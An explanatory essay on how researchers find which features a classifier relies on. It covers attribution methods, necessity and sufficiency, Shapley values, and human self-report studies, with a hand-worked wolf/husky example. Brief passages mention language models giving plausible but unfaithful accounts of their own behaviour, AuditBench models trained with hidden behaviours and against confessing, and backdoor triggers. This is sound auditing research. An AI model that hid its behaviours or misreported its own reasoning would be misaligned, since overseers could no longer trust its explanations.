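# Finding the features an AI classifier relies on, without taking its word for it

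## What it means to ask what a classifier relies on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label photographs by species or separate spam from ordinary mail, and a language model acts as a classifier whenever someone asks it for a verdict, such as whether an essay passes or fails. Programmers rarely write the sorting rule themselves. A training procedure adjusts the program on labelled examples until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule is stored in thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, so a classifier can give right answers for reasons its makers neither intended nor know about. Asking what a classifier relies on means asking which features its verdicts depend on. A feature is any property of an input that one can state and vary, such as snow in the background, the length of a muzzle, or a single word in a sentence.

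The standard illustration is a classifier for wolves and huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a simple statistical model on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers made the classifier bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice.

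The participants were 27 graduate students who had all taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's predictions, eight of which were right. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the model classified as a husky, and a husky on snow, which it classified as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned the snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

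This is a large shift in a small sample. Nearly half of the students had already suspected the snow, among other guesses, after seeing two well-chosen errors. Every student saw the explanations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of looking at the same pictures again.

### Correlation and reliance

A feature correlates with a verdict if the two tend to occur together. A model relies on a feature if the feature has a causal effect on its verdicts, so that changing the feature while keeping everything else fixed changes the verdict for at least some inputs. A feature can correlate with a verdict even if the model doesn't rely on it. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) describes a test that creates such a case. The experimenters train a network to classify shapes, then add a bright pixel to the top-left corner of every test image from one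 class. The pixel now correlates perfectly with the label, but the network can't have learned to use it because it wasn't in the training images. An explanation that attributes the verdict to the pixel is therefore wrong, because the pixel is correlated with the verdict but doesn't cause it.

To show that a classifier relies on a feature that correlates with a label, researchers have to intervene on that feature. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines models that read program code and finds tokens (the fragments of text that such models process) that correlate with particular labels in the training data. It also recovers "triggers", strings that push a model towards a chosen label. Deleting one of the suspicious tokens from a trigger weakened the trigger far more than deleting other tokens did. This result justifies the causal claim, which the statistics alone could not. The models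 had picked up these tokens from ordinary but unbalanced data, without anyone planting them.

### Why a high test score does not settle it

The husky classifier's reliance on snow is a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a plain neural network is trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network learned to go by location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners.

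The ordinary way of testing a classifier could not have caught this. Developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any coincidence in the training part is also in the test part. Two rules that agree on every picture of that kind get the same score, however large the test set is. Developers can tell the rules apart only by testing on pictures where they disagree. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new data.

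The model with the higher test accuracy can be the one that does worse on data from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two text classifiers on newsgroup posts. Before training one of them, they removed by hand many words that would not carry over to other texts. The other classifier was more accurate on held-out posts from the original collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a separate collection of texts about religion (57.3% against 69.0%).

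It matters in practice what a classifier relies on, because a model that uses the wrong feature can look accurate as long as that feature occurs together with the right one. The model fails when it meets cases where they don't occur together. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. The published accuracy would not have warned a doctor at a new hospital about this problem.

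Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such failures come from a broader gap in current systems. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) splits the handling of an unfamiliar situation into three abilities: noticing that the situation is new in a way that matters, establishing which features should settle the decision, and then deciding well. He treats choosing features as a separate skill and doubts that more data or larger models will supply it. He grants that a well-trained image model could probably tell wolves from huskies today, but says this is only because it has seen enough of both for the odd cases to count as familiar. A critic could reply that familiarity is good enough if the data are broad enough, and Armstrong's argument against that reply is theoretical, not experimental. He also says that treating all these problems as one skill is a judgement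 call. He is concerned with the features a system *should* use, but nobody can judge a system's choice of features without first knowing which ones it *does* use.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A language model will readily explain any verdict it gives, but the explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

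Jacovi and Goldberg's example shows how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a system has an extra component that writes a justification for each verdict, and its developers train this component on justifications written by people. The component learns to produce what a person would have written, but nothing in its training ties the text to what the classifier did. Attached to the husky model, it might well produce a fluent paragraph about ears and muzzles. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where the explanation has legal consequences. Language models do sometimes give such explanations of their own behavior.

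Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people whether an explanation seems plausible. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can look up the classifier's true reason and compare the explanation with it. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that researchers use proxies instead. These proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

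### Planted cues

Ribeiro and colleagues could count "snow" as the correct answer because they had planted that cue themselves. Most of the field's evidence comes from experiments like this, in which researchers plant a cue, confirm that the model relies on it, and then test whether a method or a person can find it.

The confirmation matters because a model may ignore a cue that its training data offered. In one early check, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs in pictures where the background, either sky or bamboo forest, revealed which animal it was. When they then showed it the backgrounds alone, it still sorted them with 97% accuracy.

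Two years later Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of check into a number. Take the inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class *j* with which the cue went in training. Add the cue to each. The spurious score is the share that the model now assigns to *j*:

score = P( verdict with cue added = *j* | verdict without cue ≠ *j* )

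The researchers' cues were a hospital tag on the image, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant on a cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

Their results are less encouraging than those of the husky study. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, and warned some of them beforehand about possible spurious cues. With no explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on such a cue was 4. Among people who had not been warned, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it only to 3, the middle of the scale. Even among those who had been warned, only one method lowered it to 2, and that method tests for a concept that the user has to name in advance. The visible tag was much easier to detect than the blur, but attribution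 methods, which score each part of an input for its contribution to the classifier's output, tended to highlight the tag even for models that did not rely on it. The students in the husky study had an easier task, because the snow was plainly visible and the experimenters asked them directly how the algorithm told the animals apart.

Planting a cue can also leave traces in the model, so a method that appears to find the cue may be detecting those traces instead. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied language models that had received extra training on one narrow subject. They compared each model's internal activity before and after that training, on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and the difference alone revealed the subject. An automated investigator with this information was over 30 times better at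 identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training mostly removed the traces.

What an investigator can try depends on access. With access to outputs only (black-box access), an investigator can send inputs and read answers. With access to internals (white-box access), they can also inspect and alter the numbers inside the model as it works. LIME needs only black-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and tested an automated investigator on them with tools of both kinds. These behaviours are broader than single cues, but in both cases the method of planting affects how easily an investigator can find them. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents that described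 it, others from sample conversations that displayed it. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of its attempts on the models trained on documents. On those trained on conversations, the same tool did only modestly better than plain chat, and this advantage largely disappeared when the models had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

None of this proves that natural cues are always harder to find. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports tests in which most methods for drawing a stated concept out of a language model returned the most salient feature instead. Naturally occurring features, such as political leaning, were highly salient in those tests. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on detecting hidden triggers in neural networks, warns that a detector may mistake a clean model with natural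 weaknesses for one that somebody has tampered with. A method's score on planted cues is therefore evidence of how well it finds natural ones, but how closely the two correspond is unknown.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

It helps to have a case in which nothing is unknown. Imagine a classifier of wolves and huskies that uses three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). S stands for snow in the picture, M for a long muzzle, and D for *no* visible collar. The classifier says "wolf" if there is snow, or if the muzzle is long and no collar is visible:

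wolf = S or (M and D)

Run on 100 photographs, it gives these verdicts:

| S (snow) | M (long muzzle) | D (no collar visible) | Images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 46 | wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | husky |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | husky |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | husky |

It says "wolf" 60 times and "husky" 40 times. These are the classifier's verdicts; the table is silent on what the animals really were.

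A second classifier ignores snow and labels a photograph "wolf" only if the muzzle is long and no collar is visible. The two classifiers disagree on just four of the 100 photographs, the snowy ones in which the muzzle is short or a collar shows. Someone who saw only the labels could easily mistake one classifier for the other, and the two would have identical test scores on a set without those four photographs.

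Editing the pictures works better. Replacing the snow with grass in the two photographs that show snow, a long muzzle and a collar changes both verdicts from "wolf" to "husky", so the first classifier relies on snow. But the same edit changes none of the verdicts on the 46 photographs in the top row, because a long muzzle and no collar are enough for "wolf" without snow. Snow alone is also enough. Whether snow decided those 46 verdicts therefore depends on whether a decisive feature has to be necessary, sufficient, a large contributor or merely a good predictor.

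## Four meanings of "decisive"

The classifier assigns the label "wolf" to each of the 46 photographs that show snow, a long muzzle and no collar. People can reasonably disagree about which feature decided that label, because each of four answers is correct in its own sense of "decisive". One answer is "none", because changing any single feature leaves the label the same. Another is "snow", because snow alone is enough to produce the label. A third answer might give snow most of the credit and divide the rest between the muzzle and the missing collar. A fourth names whichever feature best predicts the classifier's next hundred labels.

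### Necessity

A feature is necessary for a verdict if changing only that feature changes the verdict. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures this by searching for inputs that differ from the original only in that feature and get a different verdict, then recording how often the search succeeds.

On this photograph, the search always fails to find a single necessary feature. Removing only the snow doesn't change the verdict. Neither does shortening the muzzle or adding a collar, because the snow is still enough to produce "wolf".

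Real classifiers behave like this too. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick studied a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced one feature at a time with a value drawn at random from the population. For more than half of 19,537 people, no single replacement had any influence on the verdict. They argue that the features can still matter, because changing several together often alters the verdict.

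Which features are necessary also varies from one input to the next. The classifier labels a photograph with a long muzzle, a collar and no snow "husky". The collar and the absence of snow are both necessary for that label, because removing the collar or adding snow would change it to "wolf".

### Sufficiency

A set of features is sufficient for a verdict if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the verdict, whatever values the others take. The whole input is trivially sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, where dropping any feature loses the guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant, and *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) introduced it as a way to explain a classifier's verdict. In its example, a college rejects a student who has a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average, and nothing else in the application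 can change the decision.

The wolf photograph has two minimal sufficient sets: snow alone, and the long muzzle together with the missing collar. Neither the muzzle nor the missing collar is enough by itself.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) connects the two senses. A feature is necessary exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. Here {S} and {M, D} have no member in common, which is why no single change had any effect. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only if there is a single minimal sufficient set. That is true of the two photographs that show snow, a long muzzle and a collar, so the classifier labels them "wolf" because of the snow. For the 46 photographs without a collar, they would instead join all the sufficient sets with "or" and call the result the complete reason. Here it would be "snow, or a long muzzle and no collar".

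One can also ask for the minimal sets of features whose change could reverse the verdict. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call these contrastive explanations, and call the minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations. Turning the wolf photograph into a "husky" requires removing the snow and either shortening the muzzle or adding a collar, so the contrastive sets are {S, M} and {S, D}. Each family of sets determines the other. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets containing at least one feature from every contrastive set: {S}, because S is in both, and {M, D}, which takes one feature from each.

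A sufficient set always exists when inputs have a fixed list of features, because the complete input can serve as one, but text may not have one. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a review that consists of the word "great". It is positive, but "not great" is negative, so no part of the shorter review guarantees a positive verdict in every text that contains it. They looked for such pairs in ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text and found them in nine. For any classifier that reproduces the labels in those nine, at least one input has no sufficient part. A weaker test is whether the verdict stays the same when everything outside the chosen part is deleted. Some part always passes this test, but Weinbauer and colleagues show that on some tasks a passing explanation gives no information about the classifier.

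### When two causes are each enough

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about cases like the wolf photograph, in which two things are each enough, so neither is necessary. They call this overdetermination. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. If a cause has to be necessary, neither of them caused the fire, which is hard to believe.

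The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this conclusion. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held, and that set was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been without that condition. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) reports that Wright calls this weak necessity, because it ignores any other sufficient sets. Snow passes the test as a necessary element of {S}, and the long muzzle and the missing collar pass as necessary elements of {M, D}.

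Halpern objects that such verbal definitions leave readers to guess what counts as a "sufficient condition" or as "part" of one. He and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a formal alternative, in which equations describe how each variable depends on the others. A set of variables is an actual cause of an outcome if changing all of them would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them would not. The investigator may hold other variables fixed while making the change. As *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains, the modified version of the definition allows this only at the values those variables actually had. In the wolf example, the features do not influence one another, so holding some of them fixed makes no difference, and the actual causes are {S, M} and {S, D}, the same sets as the contrastive explanations.

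Each cause is then a set of two features, and it's unclear how responsible each feature is. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) rejects holding only the whole set responsible, because that implies no single feature is responsible. It also rejects dividing responsibility equally between the two, because that ignores the context.

Halpern describes a graded measure he developed with Hana Chockler. A feature's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that feature. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five voters must switch before any one remaining supporter could change the result, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each supporter has responsibility 1. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) apply the measure to classifiers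 in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*. They argue that both sides of "true or true" matter. An earlier benchmark counted neither, because it treated a feature as relevant only if changing it alone changed the result.

On the wolf photograph, all three features score 1/2. Removing the snow makes the muzzle and the collar each pivotal, and changing either of those makes the snow pivotal. The measure therefore gives snow and muzzle the same score, even though snow alone could have produced the verdict and the muzzle alone could not.

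There is also no agreed definition of actual cause that would settle the matter. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), Pearl's approach has inspired dozens of variants, and comparing them on test cases has not produced a consensus. Beckers adds twelve more and argues that one is better than all the others.

### Shares of the credit

*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows that computing attribution scores by hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the output changes can miss features that matter. If either input in "1 or 1" is hidden, the answer is still 1, because the remaining 1 is enough to determine it. Both inputs therefore seem irrelevant, and nothing is left to explain the answer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead consider every subset of the features, using a formula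 that Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Let v(T) be the classifier's output (1 for "wolf", 0 for "husky") when the features in the set T have their actual values and the others have baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, and |T| is the number of features in T. The last bracket is what i adds when it joins T. The factorials weight these amounts so that the result is the average of what i adds when the features join one at a time in random order.

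With a baseline in which all three features are 0, snow adds 1 when it joins the empty set (weight 1/3), the muzzle alone (1/6) or the missing collar alone (1/6). It adds nothing when it joins both, because the verdict is already "wolf". Its share is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. The muzzle and the missing collar each add 1 only when they join the other without the snow. That case has weight 1/6, so each has a share of 1/6.

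The appeal of this formula comes from a theorem. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change in output, v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

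Datta and colleagues find additivity hard to justify for classifiers. They prefer to derive the same formula by replacing the dummy and additivity axioms with the requirement that a feature should score higher in one setting than in another if its contributions are consistently higher there.

Other rules satisfy fewer of the axioms. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares several and argues that the choice should depend on the task. The Banzhaf value gives every set T the same weight, which produces 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 for the wolf photograph. These add up to 1.25, so they are not shares of a whole. Leave-one-out, which removes each feature only from the complete input, gives all three features a value of zero.

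The axioms don't determine how to choose v, and this choice matters as much as the formula. Suppose we replace the all-zero baseline with an average over all eight combinations of features. Five of the eight are classified as "wolf", which leaves 3/8 to divide. Snow gets 5/9 of this, down from a 2/3 share with the all-zero baseline. If we instead compare the photograph with one particular "husky" that has a long muzzle, a collar and no snow, then snow and the missing collar get 1/2 each, and the muzzle gets nothing because both animals have a long one.

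Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger objection. Their classifier has three features and outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0. The values of x1 and x2 guarantee this output, and x3 belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Yet if v averages over all possible values of the missing features, the Shapley values are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, so x3 gets a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant. Elsewhere they find relevant features that score 0.

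The objection is decisive against anyone who reads a non-zero Shapley value as proof that a feature helped to guarantee the verdict. It's weaker against someone who wants an average effect, because x3 does matter on inputs where x1 is 0, and the average includes those inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of v alone and proposes a v that depends on whether the features in T are sufficient for the verdict. On the wolf photograph, this again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues had already shown in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) that even the usual v measures a kind of sufficiency, the probability that the verdict holds when the features in T stay fixed. A Shapley value is then the average amount by which a feature raises that probability. They prefer to report the sufficient sets themselves, because an average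 doesn't show which combinations produced it.

### Predictive value

A feature has high predictive value if someone who knows only that feature can usually guess the verdict. Unlike the other meanings, this one applies only to a collection of inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the 100 photographs should always guess "wolf" and will make 40 errors. Someone who knows only whether there is snow should guess "wolf" if there is and "husky" if there isn't, and will make 10 errors. The muzzle alone gives 17 errors, and the collar alone gives 13.

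Watson and colleagues divide predictive value into two probabilities. The classifier labels all 50 snowy photographs "wolf", so snow's probability of sufficiency is 100%. Of the 60 photographs labelled "wolf", 50 have snow, so snow's probability of necessity is 83%. Watson and colleagues compare these figures to the precision and recall of a classifier that uses only snow. Pearl's causal version of necessity is the share of those 50 photographs whose label would change if somebody removed the snow. Only four would change, so it is 8%.

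The gap between prediction and causation can be wider still. The classifier that ignores snow and looks only for a long muzzle and no collar shows this on the same 100 photographs:

| Feature | Snow-using classifier: verdicts changed by flipping it | Errors guessing from it alone | Snow-ignoring classifier: verdicts changed by flipping it | Errors guessing from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (snow) | 44 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
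| M (long muzzle) | 20 | 17 | 67 | 17 |
| D (no collar) | 25 | 13 | 73 | 11 |

Snow predicts the snow-ignoring classifier's verdicts better than the muzzle does, even though the classifier uses the muzzle. This happens because long muzzles and missing collars usually occur together in the snowy pictures. An auditor who had only the photographs and verdicts could easily conclude that the classifier relies on snow.

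In hiring, the same confusion could have legal consequences. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company whose hiring software takes sex and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. The two are correlated with each other and with who gets the job. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded sex with a random value, the share of women hired stays at 20%. Randomizing women's lifting ability instead raises that share. The software therefore relies on lifting ability and not on sex, and the company may be able to defend using lifting ability as a business necessity.

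### One verdict and the general policy

The table also shows that a single verdict can be misleading about a classifier's general policy. Removing the snow does not change the verdict for any of the 46 photographs in the largest group. Yet across all 100 photographs, changing the snow reverses 44 verdicts, more than changing either of the other features. The same rule produces both results, but the first concerns local reliance (for one input) and the second global reliance (across many inputs).

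*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) makes this distinction for sufficient sets. "Snow guarantees 'wolf'" is true of the classifier as a whole, but it explains a particular verdict only if the photograph has snow in it. Degrees of responsibility are local too. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that they do not explain a classifier's overall behavior.

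Even a global figure depends on the collection and on the kind of change tested. Of the 44 reversals, only four come from removing snow. The other 40 come from adding it, and they include every "husky" in the collection, all of which change to "wolf". Someone who tested only by removing snow would think it had little influence.

### Features that people name and concepts that a model forms

S, M and D are descriptions that people chose. An image network computes its own intermediate quantities from pixels, and people may not have words for them. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) therefore computes minimal sufficient sets over concepts inside vision models. Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1. A set of concepts is sufficient if fixing their strengths keeps the chosen class scoring higher than every other class, whatever the strengths of the remaining concepts.

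Measuring internal features instead of inputs can change how decisive a feature appears. Suppose a network first combines the muzzle and the collar into a single internal signal for "looks wild", then outputs "wolf" if there is snow or if that signal is on. It gives the same verdicts as the original rule on every possible input. But there are now two features, each sufficient alone, and against an all-zero baseline each has a Shapley share of 1/2. Under the original rule, snow's share was 2/3.

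Naudot and colleagues warn that when analysts group features by hand, a different grouping creates a different game, and scores from the two games are not directly comparable. The verdicts alone can't establish which concepts the network forms, because that depends on its internals.

### Is there one true list?

It is tempting to think that each verdict has one true list of decisive features and that any disagreement means somebody hasn't found it yet. The argument would go like this:

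1. A classifier is a definite function, so there is a fact about what it would output for every possible input.
2. There is one correct set of features in which to describe those inputs.
3. Given those features, the facts about the outputs determine which of them are decisive.
4. Therefore each verdict has one true list of decisive features.

The first premise is safe. If a system picks its answers partly at random, one can restate the premise in terms of probabilities.

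The second premise is doubtful. Halpern points out that a model of someone's lung cancer with no variable for smoking can never identify smoking as a cause, and he thinks some choices of variables are better than others but none is the right one. The concepts a network learns do have a special status if the aim is to understand how it computes its answer. But a person whose loan application has failed can't change an intermediate value in that computation, although she can change her debts or her savings.

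The third premise can be defended by counting a feature as decisive if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Huang and Marques-Silva call such features relevant, and the contrastive sets yield exactly the same features. In the wolf example, the NESS test and Halpern's notion of part of a cause also yield the same features, S, M and D, so there is one list once the features are fixed.

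This list leaves out most of what people were disagreeing about. It doesn't show that snow alone was enough, or that a long muzzle was enough only with no collar. The complete reason shows both, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that it is unique, apart from different ways of writing the same condition. But the complete reason is a condition, "snow, or a long muzzle and no collar", rather than a list of features, and for a realistic classifier it may have to cover a very large number of sufficient sets. Anyone who wants something short enough to read has to choose what to leave out, because the classifier doesn't determine it.

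A stated purpose can determine which meaning of "decisive" to use. Datta and colleagues choose the measure, including what to compare the input with, to suit the question being asked, and Watson and colleagues let users rank the explanations they would prefer. Suppose the photograph shows a pet husky whose owner wants to contest the label. She needs a contrastive set, preferably one she can act on. She can't shorten the dog's muzzle, but she can photograph the dog on grass with its collar showing. A ranger who has to predict the classifier's next label needs to know which features have predictive value, and should look for snow. A developer who wants to repair the classifier needs to measure global reliance, and should worry most about the 40 photographs labeled "husky" that would be labeled "wolf" if they showed snow.

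This reply seems largely right, though a purpose narrows the choice without always settling it. A different owner might be able to act on either contrastive set, and a developer still has to decide which photographs to count. People also have different purposes for the same explanation. A developer who would rather not mention the snow could explain all 46 "wolf" verdicts by the long muzzle and the missing collar. That explanation is true because it names a sufficient set, but it gives the husky's owner no hint that a collar alone won't help.

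## How well people can name the cues behind their own judgements

People who explain their own judgements can leave out the decisive cue because they never realised that it affected them. Psychologists have studied this for half a century, often by changing one thing in a situation, measuring whether people's judgements change, and then asking those people what influenced them.

### The case against self-report

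Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

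In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. The pair "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average rate of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers, although nearly all could still recall them. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

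Some of these students may have been right, because if 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, the word pair made the difference for only about half of those who said it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more.

People also credit cues that had no effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some of them read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

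Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by applying a theory, mostly shared within their culture, about what causes judgements of that kind. A shopper explaining why they prefer one pair of stockings thinks about why people like stockings. The knit and sheerness seem like plausible reasons, but the position on the table doesn't. If this is correct, people's reports will be accurate whenever the shared theory fits the case, and an outsider who knows the theory should identify the causes just as accurately.

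Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions. They asked women to read a long file about a woman applying for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Different versions of the file varied whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the readers expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file said how such factors would affect their own ratings. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

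| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where the culture is clear about what should count, but the observers, who had read nothing, were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to what had affected them, yet still agreed closely with the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

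That is a good standard, but this experiment applies it weakly. Each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, and an average over many readers can't show whether any one reader knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, but that they were no better at predicting which cues would have an effect than their subjects were at reporting which ones had.

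### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test the reasons individuals give. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

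People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Counting every sign of detection, including those that emerged only in a later interview, people detected at most 26% of all swaps. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that these interviews confirmed people had missed the swaps and had not just been afraid to mention them.

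The researchers call this effect choice blindness. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, rated them as just as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some people justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, so it can't have been their reason. Others cited a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

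These results show that a confident, detailed reason is poor evidence that the reason affected the judgement. They don't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise but describe as a radical reading. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* gives some grounds for caution about that reading. Among the responses of people who missed a swap, 62% still adhered to their initial preferences, and only 20% implied a significant change of preference. Many people who miss a swap may therefore still remember something about what they wanted.

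### Policy capturing

The experiments so far changed one or two things at a time. Policy capturing estimates how much weight a person gives to every cue on a list, and then compares those weights with what the person says. It has four steps:

1. Present the person with many cases, each described by the same cues, and record a judgement of each case.
2. Fit a formula to the judgements: judgement = b₀ + b₁ × cue₁ + b₂ × cue₂ + … + error. The usual method, linear regression, finds the weights b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.
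3. Ask the person how much weight each cue had.
4. Compare the stated weights with the fitted ones.

Suppose a person sorts the 100 photographs of wolves and huskies by the snow-using classifier's rule, which labels a photograph "wolf" if it shows snow, or if the animal has a long muzzle and no collar. With "wolf" coded as 1 and "husky" as 0, regression gives snow a weight of 0.44, a missing collar 0.39 and a long muzzle 0.32. If every total above 0.5 counts as "wolf", the formula reproduces 99 of the 100 verdicts. But it is a misleading description of the rule, because it doesn't show that snow alone was always enough for a verdict of "wolf".

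A second person follows the same rule as the classifier that ignores snow, but the same regression still gives snow a weight of 0.21. If she says the snow made no difference to her, she is right, but a researcher who trusts the fitted weights will conclude that she lacks insight. The formula has no term for the *combination* of muzzle and collar, and because that combination is common in the snowy photographs, the regression attributes some of its effect to snow. If all eight combinations of cues appeared equally often, the weight of snow would be 0. Researchers who want to test people's reports should therefore choose cases in which the cues vary independently.

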